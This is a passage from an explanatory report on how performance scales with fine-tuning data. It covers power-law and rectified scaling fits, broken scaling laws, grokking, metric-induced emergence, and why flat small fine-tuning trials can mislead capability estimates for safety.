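# Which tasks break smooth data scaling during fine-tuning, and why it matters for safety

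## Learning curves in fine-tuning and the ways they depart from smooth improvement

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that has already had a long, general first round of training. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a customer-service assistant, a coding tool or a specialist in some narrow task. Performance usually improves smoothly as developers add examples, quickly at first and then more slowly. On some tasks, however, it stays flat as the dataset grows, often near the level of guessing, and then rises steeply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Most known cases involve arithmetic or other tasks with an exact procedure. This matters for AI safety because developers use small fine-tuning experiments to judge what a model might do after larger ones.

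### Pretraining, fine-tuning and what people measure

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step so that the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning methods by the AI company Thinking Machines.

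Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a much smaller, curated dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, which receive a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) trains only 64,000. For most fine-tuning, LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge,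 2026) compared the two methods on nine pretrained models and four commercial datasets, and found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Loss is the usual measure of error. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training loss is measured on the examples the model learns from, and test loss on examples held back from training. A model that only memorises will have a low training loss and a high test loss. Researchers say "validation loss" when they also use the held-back examples to choose settings. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a coarser measure than loss. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 20% but a wrong answer is still more likely, loss falls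 and accuracy may not change.

### Data scaling curves and training curves

People use "learning curve" for at least two kinds of graph. A data scaling curve plots the performance of separately trained models against the number of examples each received. A training curve plots one model's performance against training steps in a single run. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reserve the term for data scaling curves and warn that much of the neural network literature uses it for training curves. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, adds a third kind, which plots performance against resources such as model size or computing power. Novikov holds that a description of a curve's shape is meaningless unless the horizontal axis is named.

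A training curve can contain a jump even when the data scaling curve is smooth. In an invented example, a firm wants a model to sort customers' emails into 20 department codes, and it fine-tunes four copies of the same pretrained model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 emails. Early in every run, the model replies in full sentences and scores zero because the scoring accepts only a bare code. Around step 40 it switches to codes, and accuracy jumps to 60% within a few steps, then rises slowly. The finished copies score 72%, 78%, 83% and 87%. These scores form a smooth data scaling curve because all four runs continued past the jump.

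The reverse can happen too. Suppose the right code depended on a hidden arithmetic rule applied to the customer's account number. In the three smaller runs, the model might memorise its training emails, so that training loss falls as usual but test accuracy stays at the guessing rate of 5%, while the model trained on 4,000 emails learns the rule. The data scaling curve would then show a clear jump, with no sign of it in any of the three smaller runs.

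Real fine-tuning runs also depart from smooth improvement, though less dramatically. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples from 5,000 to 15,000, with one pass over the data, and test loss fell by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another. When they kept the same 5,000 examples and varied the number of passes, loss was lowest at about two passes and then rose through the eighth, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. Scores from an automated judge of task quality held steady or rose over those passes, so whether more training helped depended on the measure.

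In practice, the amount of data and the number of training steps also tend to increase together. With eight examples per step and one pass over the data, 1,000 examples make 125 steps and 2,000 make 250. Adding data this way also lengthens training, so the resulting curve cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps.

### The power law as the standard of smoothness

The usual description of a smooth data scaling curve is a power law with a floor:

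$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much data were added. $A$ sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast that part shrinks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the reducible part by the same factor, $2^{-b}$.

With the invented values $E = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$ and $A = 3.18$, the loss is 0.9 at 1,000 examples, and each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the remaining loss above the floor $E$.

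| Training examples | Test loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.900 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.825 | 0.075 |
| 4,000 | 0.764 | 0.061 |
| 8,000 | 0.714 | 0.050 |

The first thousand extra examples reduce the loss more than the last four thousand. Halving the reducible loss takes about ten times the data, but this figure depends heavily on the learning curve's exponent. Viering and Loog report that exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 in a large survey of image, speech and language tasks. At 0.07, halving the reducible loss would take some 20,000 times the data.

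Researchers fit this form to fine-tuning as well as to training from scratch. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to relate loss to the number of target-task examples, and *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to predict loss in each of several subject domains from a few small runs.

A power law is not guaranteed to fit, though. Subtracting the floor and plotting both axes on a logarithmic scale turns a power law into a straight line, but many other curves also look nearly straight over a short range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between regimes. Viering and Loog reviewed decades of fitted curves and concluded that no universal model exists and that power laws are at most a good candidate for deep networks.

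One explanation for smooth improvement also suggests where it might fail. Novikov models learning as encountering separate situations, each mastered the first time it comes up. If a few situations are common and many are rare, in the right proportions, the unmastered share falls as a power law, because there is always a slightly rarer situation left to learn. The model leaves out generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges, so it cannot represent a task where learning one rule solves every case at once.

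Pretraining changes where a model starts on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained a small model on ordinary text and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 characters of Python code. A model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed roughly 1,000 times as much Python to reach the same loss. This advantage shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows. If pretraining taught a model something relevant to the task, the model may therefore start past a plateau that it would have hit if trained from scratch.

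### Departures from the power law

Many curves begin with an initial plateau. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) sketches a typical data scaling curve that starts with a "small data region", where models learn little from so few examples. Their error stays close to that of guessing, and adding examples barely lowers it. After this region, error falls as a power law. An initial plateau does not by itself imply a jump, since the curve can leave it gradually.

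A jump is a large improvement over a narrow range of data or steps, following a plateau. Viering and Loog constructed a simple example of a jump as the amount of data grows. Each example has 100 numbers and belongs to one of two classes; 99 of the numbers are pure noise, and the last is a tiny value whose sign indicates the class. The error rate of a simple linear classifier changes abruptly when the number of examples reaches 100. Theorists have derived similar jumps for very simple networks with two-valued weights, which guess at random until there are more examples than weights. Viering and Loog caution that such transitions should be more gradual in real settings, and they found few applied studies with a distinct plateau in the middle of the curve. Novikov describes a plateau in human learning, from an 1899 study of telegraph operators whose measured speed stalled while they moved from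 reading letters to reading whole words. Some apparent jumps come only from the scoring, when a pass mark makes steady improvement look sudden.

Grokking is generalisation to unseen examples that arrives long after a model has fitted its training examples. It differs from other jumps because training accuracy is already near perfect throughout the plateau, so learning appears to have finished. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network from random weights on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round to zero at 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

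That result concerns training steps, but the length of the delay depends on dataset size. On a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. A data scaling curve drawn with a fixed number of steps per run will therefore show a jump at the dataset size where the delay just fits within that number of steps. Training for more steps moves the jump toward smaller datasets, down to the critical dataset size, below which a model memorises and never generalises however long it trains.

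Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to practical fine-tuning. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as datasets grow, and that attempts to produce the standard form in realistic settings have failed.

In early saturation, the curve flattens at the other end, and more data stops helping sooner than the earlier slope would suggest. Sometimes the model has reached the floor $E$, for instance because some answers in the data are wrong, and sometimes the adapter is too small. Thinking Machines trained adapters of many ranks on pretrained models, using each dataset only once so that every step had new examples. For large adapters and full fine-tuning, loss fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. Small adapters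 fell behind that trend at a point that depended on their rank. They kept improving, but less efficiently, so the slowdown came from the method rather than the task.

More data can also make a model worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five pretrained Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Accuracy rose from 60 examples to a peak at 240, then usually fell. At 1,920 examples, one model scored about 9% lower than at its peak after training on facts it had never recalled correctly, and about 14% lower after training on facts it recalled some of the time. Each run made a single pass through the data in batches of eight, so training took 240 steps with 1,920 examples and only 30 with 240. The longer training may have caused some of the decline. Viering and Loog distinguish two patterns of decline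 in simpler learners. In "dipping", performance gets worse and never recovers, even with unlimited data. In "peaking", the error rises to a maximum, then falls as the dataset grows further.

### Why a flat trial can mislead

Developers run fine-tuning trials to learn what a model could do with more training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of OpenAI's o3 model, which contributed to the decision to release it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such worst-case trials as necessary because ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on what a modified model could do. But someone else may later fine-tune the model with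 a larger budget than the trial had. Suppose a dangerous skill shows no improvement between 500 and 4,000 examples. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the reducible loss would have fallen by nearly half over that range, so if the curve is smooth, a flat result is good evidence that little more improvement is coming. If the task is one that jumps, a developer would see the same flat result just before the jump. How to interpret a flat result may depend on whether fine-tuning is bringing out a skill the model already has (elicitation) or giving it one it lacked (teaching). The developer may be unable to tell from the trial alone, since the curve is flat both when the loss has reached its floor and when it is on a plateau before a drop.

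## Fitted curves: how performance grows with fine-tuning data on ordinary tasks

Several research groups have measured how performance scales with fine-tuning data and looked for formulas that fit the curves. On translation, summarisation, coding and similar tasks, nearly all the curves are gradual. But many start with a stretch of slow improvement that an ordinary power law cannot fit, and a small trial may cover only that stretch.

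### Early laws for transfer

In their Python experiments, Hernandez and colleagues measured the value of pretraining in units of data. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the fine-tuned model. One formula fitted their results over several orders of magnitude:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

The fitted equation is $D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta}$, where $D_T$ measures transfer from pretraining, $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For transfer from English text to Python, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. Ten times more Python raises $D_T by only about 50%, and making the model ten times larger increases transfer about as much as making the fine-tuning dataset a hundred times larger. When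 half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, $k$ was eleven times higher and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, so pretraining helped more when there was little Python data, but its benefit faded faster as the data grew.

The formula holds only where data is scarce. With plenty of Python data, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They tested only next-token prediction, and only on Python.

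Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, moved to translation and summarisation, with pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. They proposed a multiplicative law:

$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{a} D^{b}} + E$$

$D$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $X$ is a second resource, such as model size or the amount of pretraining data. Because the two factors multiply, doubling the fine-tuning data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at any model size. In the experiments, a larger model helped more than more pretraining data did. Neither this law nor the earlier one can describe a task on which improvement is slow at first and then speeds up.

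### The rectified scaling law

Researchers saw the slow start when they included much smaller datasets. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 pretrained models, most with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were English-to-Chinese translation, news headline writing, and FLAN, a broad mixture of instructions. They doubled the dataset size repeatedly, from 200 examples to 1,638,400.

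One of the translation models, LaMini-GPT-1.5B, shows the pattern well. Going from 200 to 12,800 examples, a 64-fold increase, lowered its test loss from 2.71 to 2.33, or 14%. The next 64-fold increase lowered it to 0.91, or 61%. On logarithmic axes the curve became steeper, and Lin and colleagues proved that a power law with a floor can never do that, because its slope can only stay the same or flatten. They added one term:

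$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{b}} + E$$

As before, $D$ is the number of examples, $E$ is the floor and $b$ is the exponent, while $B$ replaces $A$. The new term, $D_l$, is the "pre-learned data size", which represents the amount of task data that pretraining is equivalent to. Because the formula adds $D_l$ to $D^{b}$ rather than to $D$, it corresponds to $D_l^{1/b}$ examples.

When $D$ is small, $D^{b}$ is small next to $D_l$, so extra examples barely change the denominator and the loss stays near its starting value, $B/D_l + E$. Lin and colleagues call this the pre-power phase. Once $D^{b}$ is much larger than $D_l$, $D_l$ hardly matters and the curve follows an ordinary power law. The reducible loss has halved when $D^{b}$ equals $D_l$.

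A larger $D_l$ delays the fall in loss because it takes more examples for $D^{b}$ to reach a similar size. For example, suppose two invented tasks both have $b = 0.5$ and $E = 1$. The first has $D_l = 20$ and $B = 60$, and the second has $D_l = 200$ and $B = 600$, so both start at a loss of 4.

| Training examples | Loss with $D_l = 20$ | Loss with $D_l = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.86 |
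| 1,000 | 2.16 | 3.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.18 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

The second task needs a hundred times as much data to reach any given loss. Lin and colleagues also derived the dataset size at which the curve is steepest on logarithmic axes:

$$D^{*} = \left(D_l^{2} + \frac{B D_l}{E}\right)^{1/(2b)}$$

This comes to 1,600 examples for the first task and 160,000 for the second. If a developer tested the second task at 100 and 1,000 examples and extended a straight line through the two results on logarithmic axes, they would expect a loss of about 2.9 at a million examples. The true value is 1.5.

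The new formula fitted the real data much better than the old one, with an average error of 0.007 instead of 0.036 on a logarithmic scale. Both formulas have four adjustable parameters, so the improvement does not come from extra parameters. The improvement was largest for small models, and the two formulas did about equally well for OPT-6.7B, the biggest model in the set.

The slow phase is still very different from a jump. Under this formula, doubling the data removes at most a fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$ of the reducible loss, which is 29% when $b$ is 0.5, so an abrupt drop would require a very large $b$. LaMini-GPT-1.5B's translation loss never fell by more than 16% in one doubling.

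Short training may also explain part of the slow phase. Lin and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through each dataset, with at least 64 examples per step, so a run on 200 examples was limited to about 80 steps. Runs on the largest datasets could take hundreds of thousands of steps.

It is also unclear what $D_l$ measures. Lin and colleagues found that stronger models left the slow phase with less data. But if stronger models have learned more about the task in pretraining, they should have a larger $D_l$, which on its own makes the slow phase longer. The other fitted parameters must offset this effect, so $D_l$ doesn't directly measure what a model learned in pretraining. Almost all the models entered the power-law phase once their test loss fell below 2.2, and Lin and colleagues have no explanation for that number.

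Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a theory in *LENSLLM*. They derived an upper bound on test loss with two terms that shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows, one in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$ and the other to $n^{-\beta_3}$. In their account, the first term dominates in the slow phase, when the loss is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and the second dominates later. This doesn't fit the measured curves well, because the second term can dominate at large $n$ only if it shrinks more slowly than the first. The bound therefore flattens with more data, whereas the measured curves get steeper. An upper bound also need not have the same shape as the loss itself.

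### Curves with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. It joins several power-law segments, each with its own slope. With a single break, it is:

$$L(D) = E + A\,D^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{D}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

The break lies at dataset size $d$. The reducible loss falls with exponent $c_0$ well below $d$, where the bracket is close to 1, and with exponent $c_0 + c_1$ well above it. The smaller $f$ is, the sharper the change. Each further break adds a bracket and three parameters.

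Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to results on four-digit addition, with the number of training examples on the horizontal axis. The curve changes slowly at first and then falls steeply, and the formula fits both parts. This shows that the formula can describe an abrupt change, but the models were trained from random weights, so the result does not show that fine-tuning a pretrained model produces one.

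Fitting the formula cannot locate a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Suppose $c_1 = 1.5$, $f = 0.1$ and the break is at 10,000 examples. At 5,000 examples, the bracket lowers the reducible loss by about 0.015%, far less than the difference between two runs with different seeds. At 20,000 examples, the reduction is 65%. Someone whose largest run used 5,000 examples could fit a break at 10,000, one at 100,000 or none at all, and all three fits would look equally good.

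A gradual break is easier to detect. With $f = 1$ and everything else unchanged, the bracket already lowers the reducible loss by 13% at 1,000 examples and by 46% at 5,000. So extrapolation is most likely to miss the sharpest changes, which would also matter most in a safety trial.

### Recent curves for task performance

These formulas all describe loss, but developers usually care about how many tasks a model gets right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on up to about 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, and the curves were least regular for instruction following.

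The mathematics test used school word problems, which involve a lot of arithmetic, but performance did not jump. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as Raghavendra and colleagues added data. The curve may have been gradual because these models could already do some arithmetic before fine-tuning. However, the fits use only a handful of dataset sizes per task, and accuracy cannot keep rising as a power law because it cannot exceed 100%.

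Other curves flatten early. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, trained Qwen-3-8B to compare two accounts of the same event and extract the statements that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. The full training set had 16,916 pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the right statements that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

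| Training data | Agreeing statements | Conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| 25% (about 4,200 pairs) | 57.8 | 47.9 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 50.8 |

A quarter of the data produced about nine-tenths of the total gain, and even 10% produced a large improvement. But 10% is about 1,700 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve is smooth or jumps below that point.

Performance followed a similar curve on a much harder task. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on records of stronger models fixing real software bugs. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, where a solution counts only if it passes every test. The share of solved tasks rose from 6.2% with no training samples to 57.8% with about 60,000, and the gains levelled off after about 48,000.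 Song and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data adds about the same number of percentage points.

Two details make this curve harder to interpret. First, the 6.2% baseline also appears in the paper's comparison of published systems, where it belongs to a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). If the curve uses that same score, part of the first rise may come from the change of scaffold. Second, training made five passes through the 12,567 records left after filtering, or about 63,000 in total, so the "60,000 samples" may include repeats. If they do, the horizontal axis is closer to training steps than to the number of different examples.

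The model could still improve after its performance levelled off. Reinforcement learning raised the share of solved tasks to 61.4%, and generating eight attempts and choosing the most promising one raised it to 70.8%.

### When repeating data beats adding it

Whether a model trains on new examples or repeated ones can reverse the direction of a performance curve. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on worked solutions, many of them thousands of tokens long. They kept training at 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and varied how many different examples they used. The scores below are averages over two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

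| Different examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Much of the apparent harm from training Olmo3-7B on more data comes from unfinished answers, which score zero. After a single pass, the models reached a conclusion in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 passes. This is why Olmo3-7B scored only 11.5% after one pass on four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%.

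Repeating the training examples stopped helping at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token in them. By then, its loss on held-out solutions had been rising for some time, even though it was solving more problems. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that loss and judged quality diverged in their commercial datasets. For Qwen3-4B, further repetition eventually made performance worse.

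More examples still helped when the number of passes stayed fixed. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600. When a much weaker model wrote the solutions, the average rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%. A data scaling curve can thus rise, stay flat or fall depending on the quality of the examples and on whether the experimenter fixes steps or passes. A trial that makes one pass through a large dataset could also seriously underestimate how well the same model would perform after several passes through a small part of it.

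### How common smooth scaling is

These studies each cover too few tasks to estimate how often smooth scaling fails. The best-known count comes from a different setting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had published a year earlier. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved in a sudden "breakthrough".

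The models in that count were not fine-tuned on the tasks. Gadre and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then tested them by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. Each curve plots task score against pretraining loss, so it shows how the score changes as the model gets better at predicting text in general. The 39% therefore doesn't directly measure how often fine-tuning on more examples of a task leads to a smooth curve. It also doesn't mean that the other 61% of tasks jump, since breakthroughs were only one of the five irregular patterns.

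The study shows that a task score can change irregularly while loss improves steadily, so a smooth loss curve in fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the score will change. The choice of metric explains some of these cases, but not all.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the shape for a single task could change with the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in another group's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' data but not in the other group's, where the models covered too narrow a range of pretraining loss for the trend to be visible. A label such as "smooth" or "flat" therefore applies to a task only for a particular measured range and test procedure.

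### What curve fitting can show

Within the range of the data, a good fit summarises the results and can help with practical decisions. Lin and colleagues used theirs to choose which of the 30 models to fine-tune on a full dataset. Their method trains each model on a series of small subsets, discards the results that seem to belong to the slow phase, fits a straight line to the rest and extends it. With 1/512 of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.91 for headline writing, 0.62 for translation and 0.46 for the FLAN mixture. The method predicts less well when every available result lies in the slow phase, because there is no straight section to extend.

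A fit does not explain why a curve has its shape. In the translation experiment, OPT-6.7B's loss fell only from 1.99 to 1.74 between 200 and 1.6 million examples. The loss of GPT-2, which is about fifty times smaller and splits text into tokens in nearly the same way, fell from 3.08 to 0.93. Both the rectified law and the ordinary power law fit OPT-6.7B's almost flat curve closely. The larger model may have been near the lowest loss it could reach, in a slow phase that would have ended with more data, or trained with unsuitable settings. The fitted curve is compatible with all three explanations, and choosing between them would take further experiments, such as training with different settings or on a much larger dataset.

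## Measurement studies: jumps made by the metric and jumps hidden by averaging

The shape of a learning curve depends partly on how researchers score the answers and what they average over. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, and averaging can hide a series of jumps in a smooth curve. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining or from comparing models of different sizes, and only one of the experiments below varies how much task data a pretrained model receives. But the arithmetic of scoring and averaging doesn't depend on what the horizontal axis measures, so it applies to fine-tuning too.

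### How exact-match scoring creates a jump

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported cases come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and its errors on different tokens are independent. It then gets all $n$ tokens right with probability $p^n$. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for a completely right answer, so it measures $p^n$ and not $p$. For a ten-token answer:

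| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers completely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in a typical answer but raises the exact-match score by only 11 percentage points. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and adds 49 points. On a test with 100 questions, a model at 0.5 would score zero about nine times in ten and appear to have no ability.

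Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. Performance improved smoothly by that measure. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

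They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, where more than 92% of the jumps claimed by other researchers appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two measures. In a more direct test, they rescored the LaMDA models, which had shown jumps in multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

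### How steep a rise scoring can explain

The same formula limits how much exact-match scoring can explain. Suppose loss per token follows a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, $AD^{-b}$, with no floor. The probability of a right token is $e^{-AD^{-b}}$, so the exact-match score for an $n$-token answer is

$$e^{-nAD^{-b}}$$

When the data doubles, this score can rise by at most about 13 percentage points if $b = 0.5$ and about 8 if $b = 0.3$. A longer answer moves the rise to a larger dataset but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis.

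So exact match can turn steady progress into a long flat stretch followed by a noticeable climb, which can mislead someone running a small trial. But it can't make a score jump from near zero to near perfect in one doubling of the data unless the loss is also falling unusually fast or the errors are far from independent. The GPT-3 results look more sudden than this partly because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

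### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink as model size increases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds modular arithmetic, French–English translation and a task about the periodic table.

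The survey also criticises the automatic test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. That test divides the range of scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the test gives a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the score rises 70 points at the last step.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar disagreement on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Plotted against pretraining loss, accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Switching to the Brier score had removed the jumps for LaMDA, so whether it does so depends on the models and tasks.

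Jumps can also appear in the probability of a single token, which doesn't depend on getting a whole string of tokens right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints from pretraining small Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next token stayed very low and then leapt between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This is strong evidence of a real change, though a plot of probability can hide early progress, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% halves the loss but is almost invisible on the plot.

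Another reply is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little use. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares exact-match scoring to testing whether an athlete can clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks require every step to be right, and it may be impossible to break a task into steps before anyone has solved it.

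The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. For a safety test, a sharp metric may be the right measure of what a model can do today, while a continuous metric is more likely to show that the model is getting closer to doing more. Wei agrees that a continuous metric would be very valuable if it could predict the sharp one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

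### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability breaks down. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with pretraining compute on the horizontal axis.

A model first assigns a probability to the right answer out of everything it could write. The scoring software then discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The model gets the point if the right choice has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high,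 and the share was even lower for accuracy.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong choice on each question. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because moving probability from one wrong choice to another changes the score only when one of them is close to beating the right answer.

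The Brier score is continuous but also depends on the wrong choices, and it did not restore the lost predictability. A continuous measure can therefore remove a jump and still be hard to forecast. In a fine-tuning trial, loss on the right answers could fall smoothly while accuracy depended on how training changed the probabilities of the wrong ones, so recording the probability of every choice is useful.

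### Steps inside a smooth loss curve

Averaging can cause the opposite error, because an average can improve smoothly even when its parts don't. The exact-match formula assumes that every token has the same accuracy. But an average accuracy of 0.9 on a ten-token answer could also come from a model that always gets nine tokens right and the tenth wrong. The exact-match score would then be zero instead of the 35% the formula predicts, and it would jump to 100% when the model learned the tenth token.

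Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined the parts directly in more than 110 pretraining runs. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set, counting the same word in two different passages as two tokens. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)\big)\right]$$

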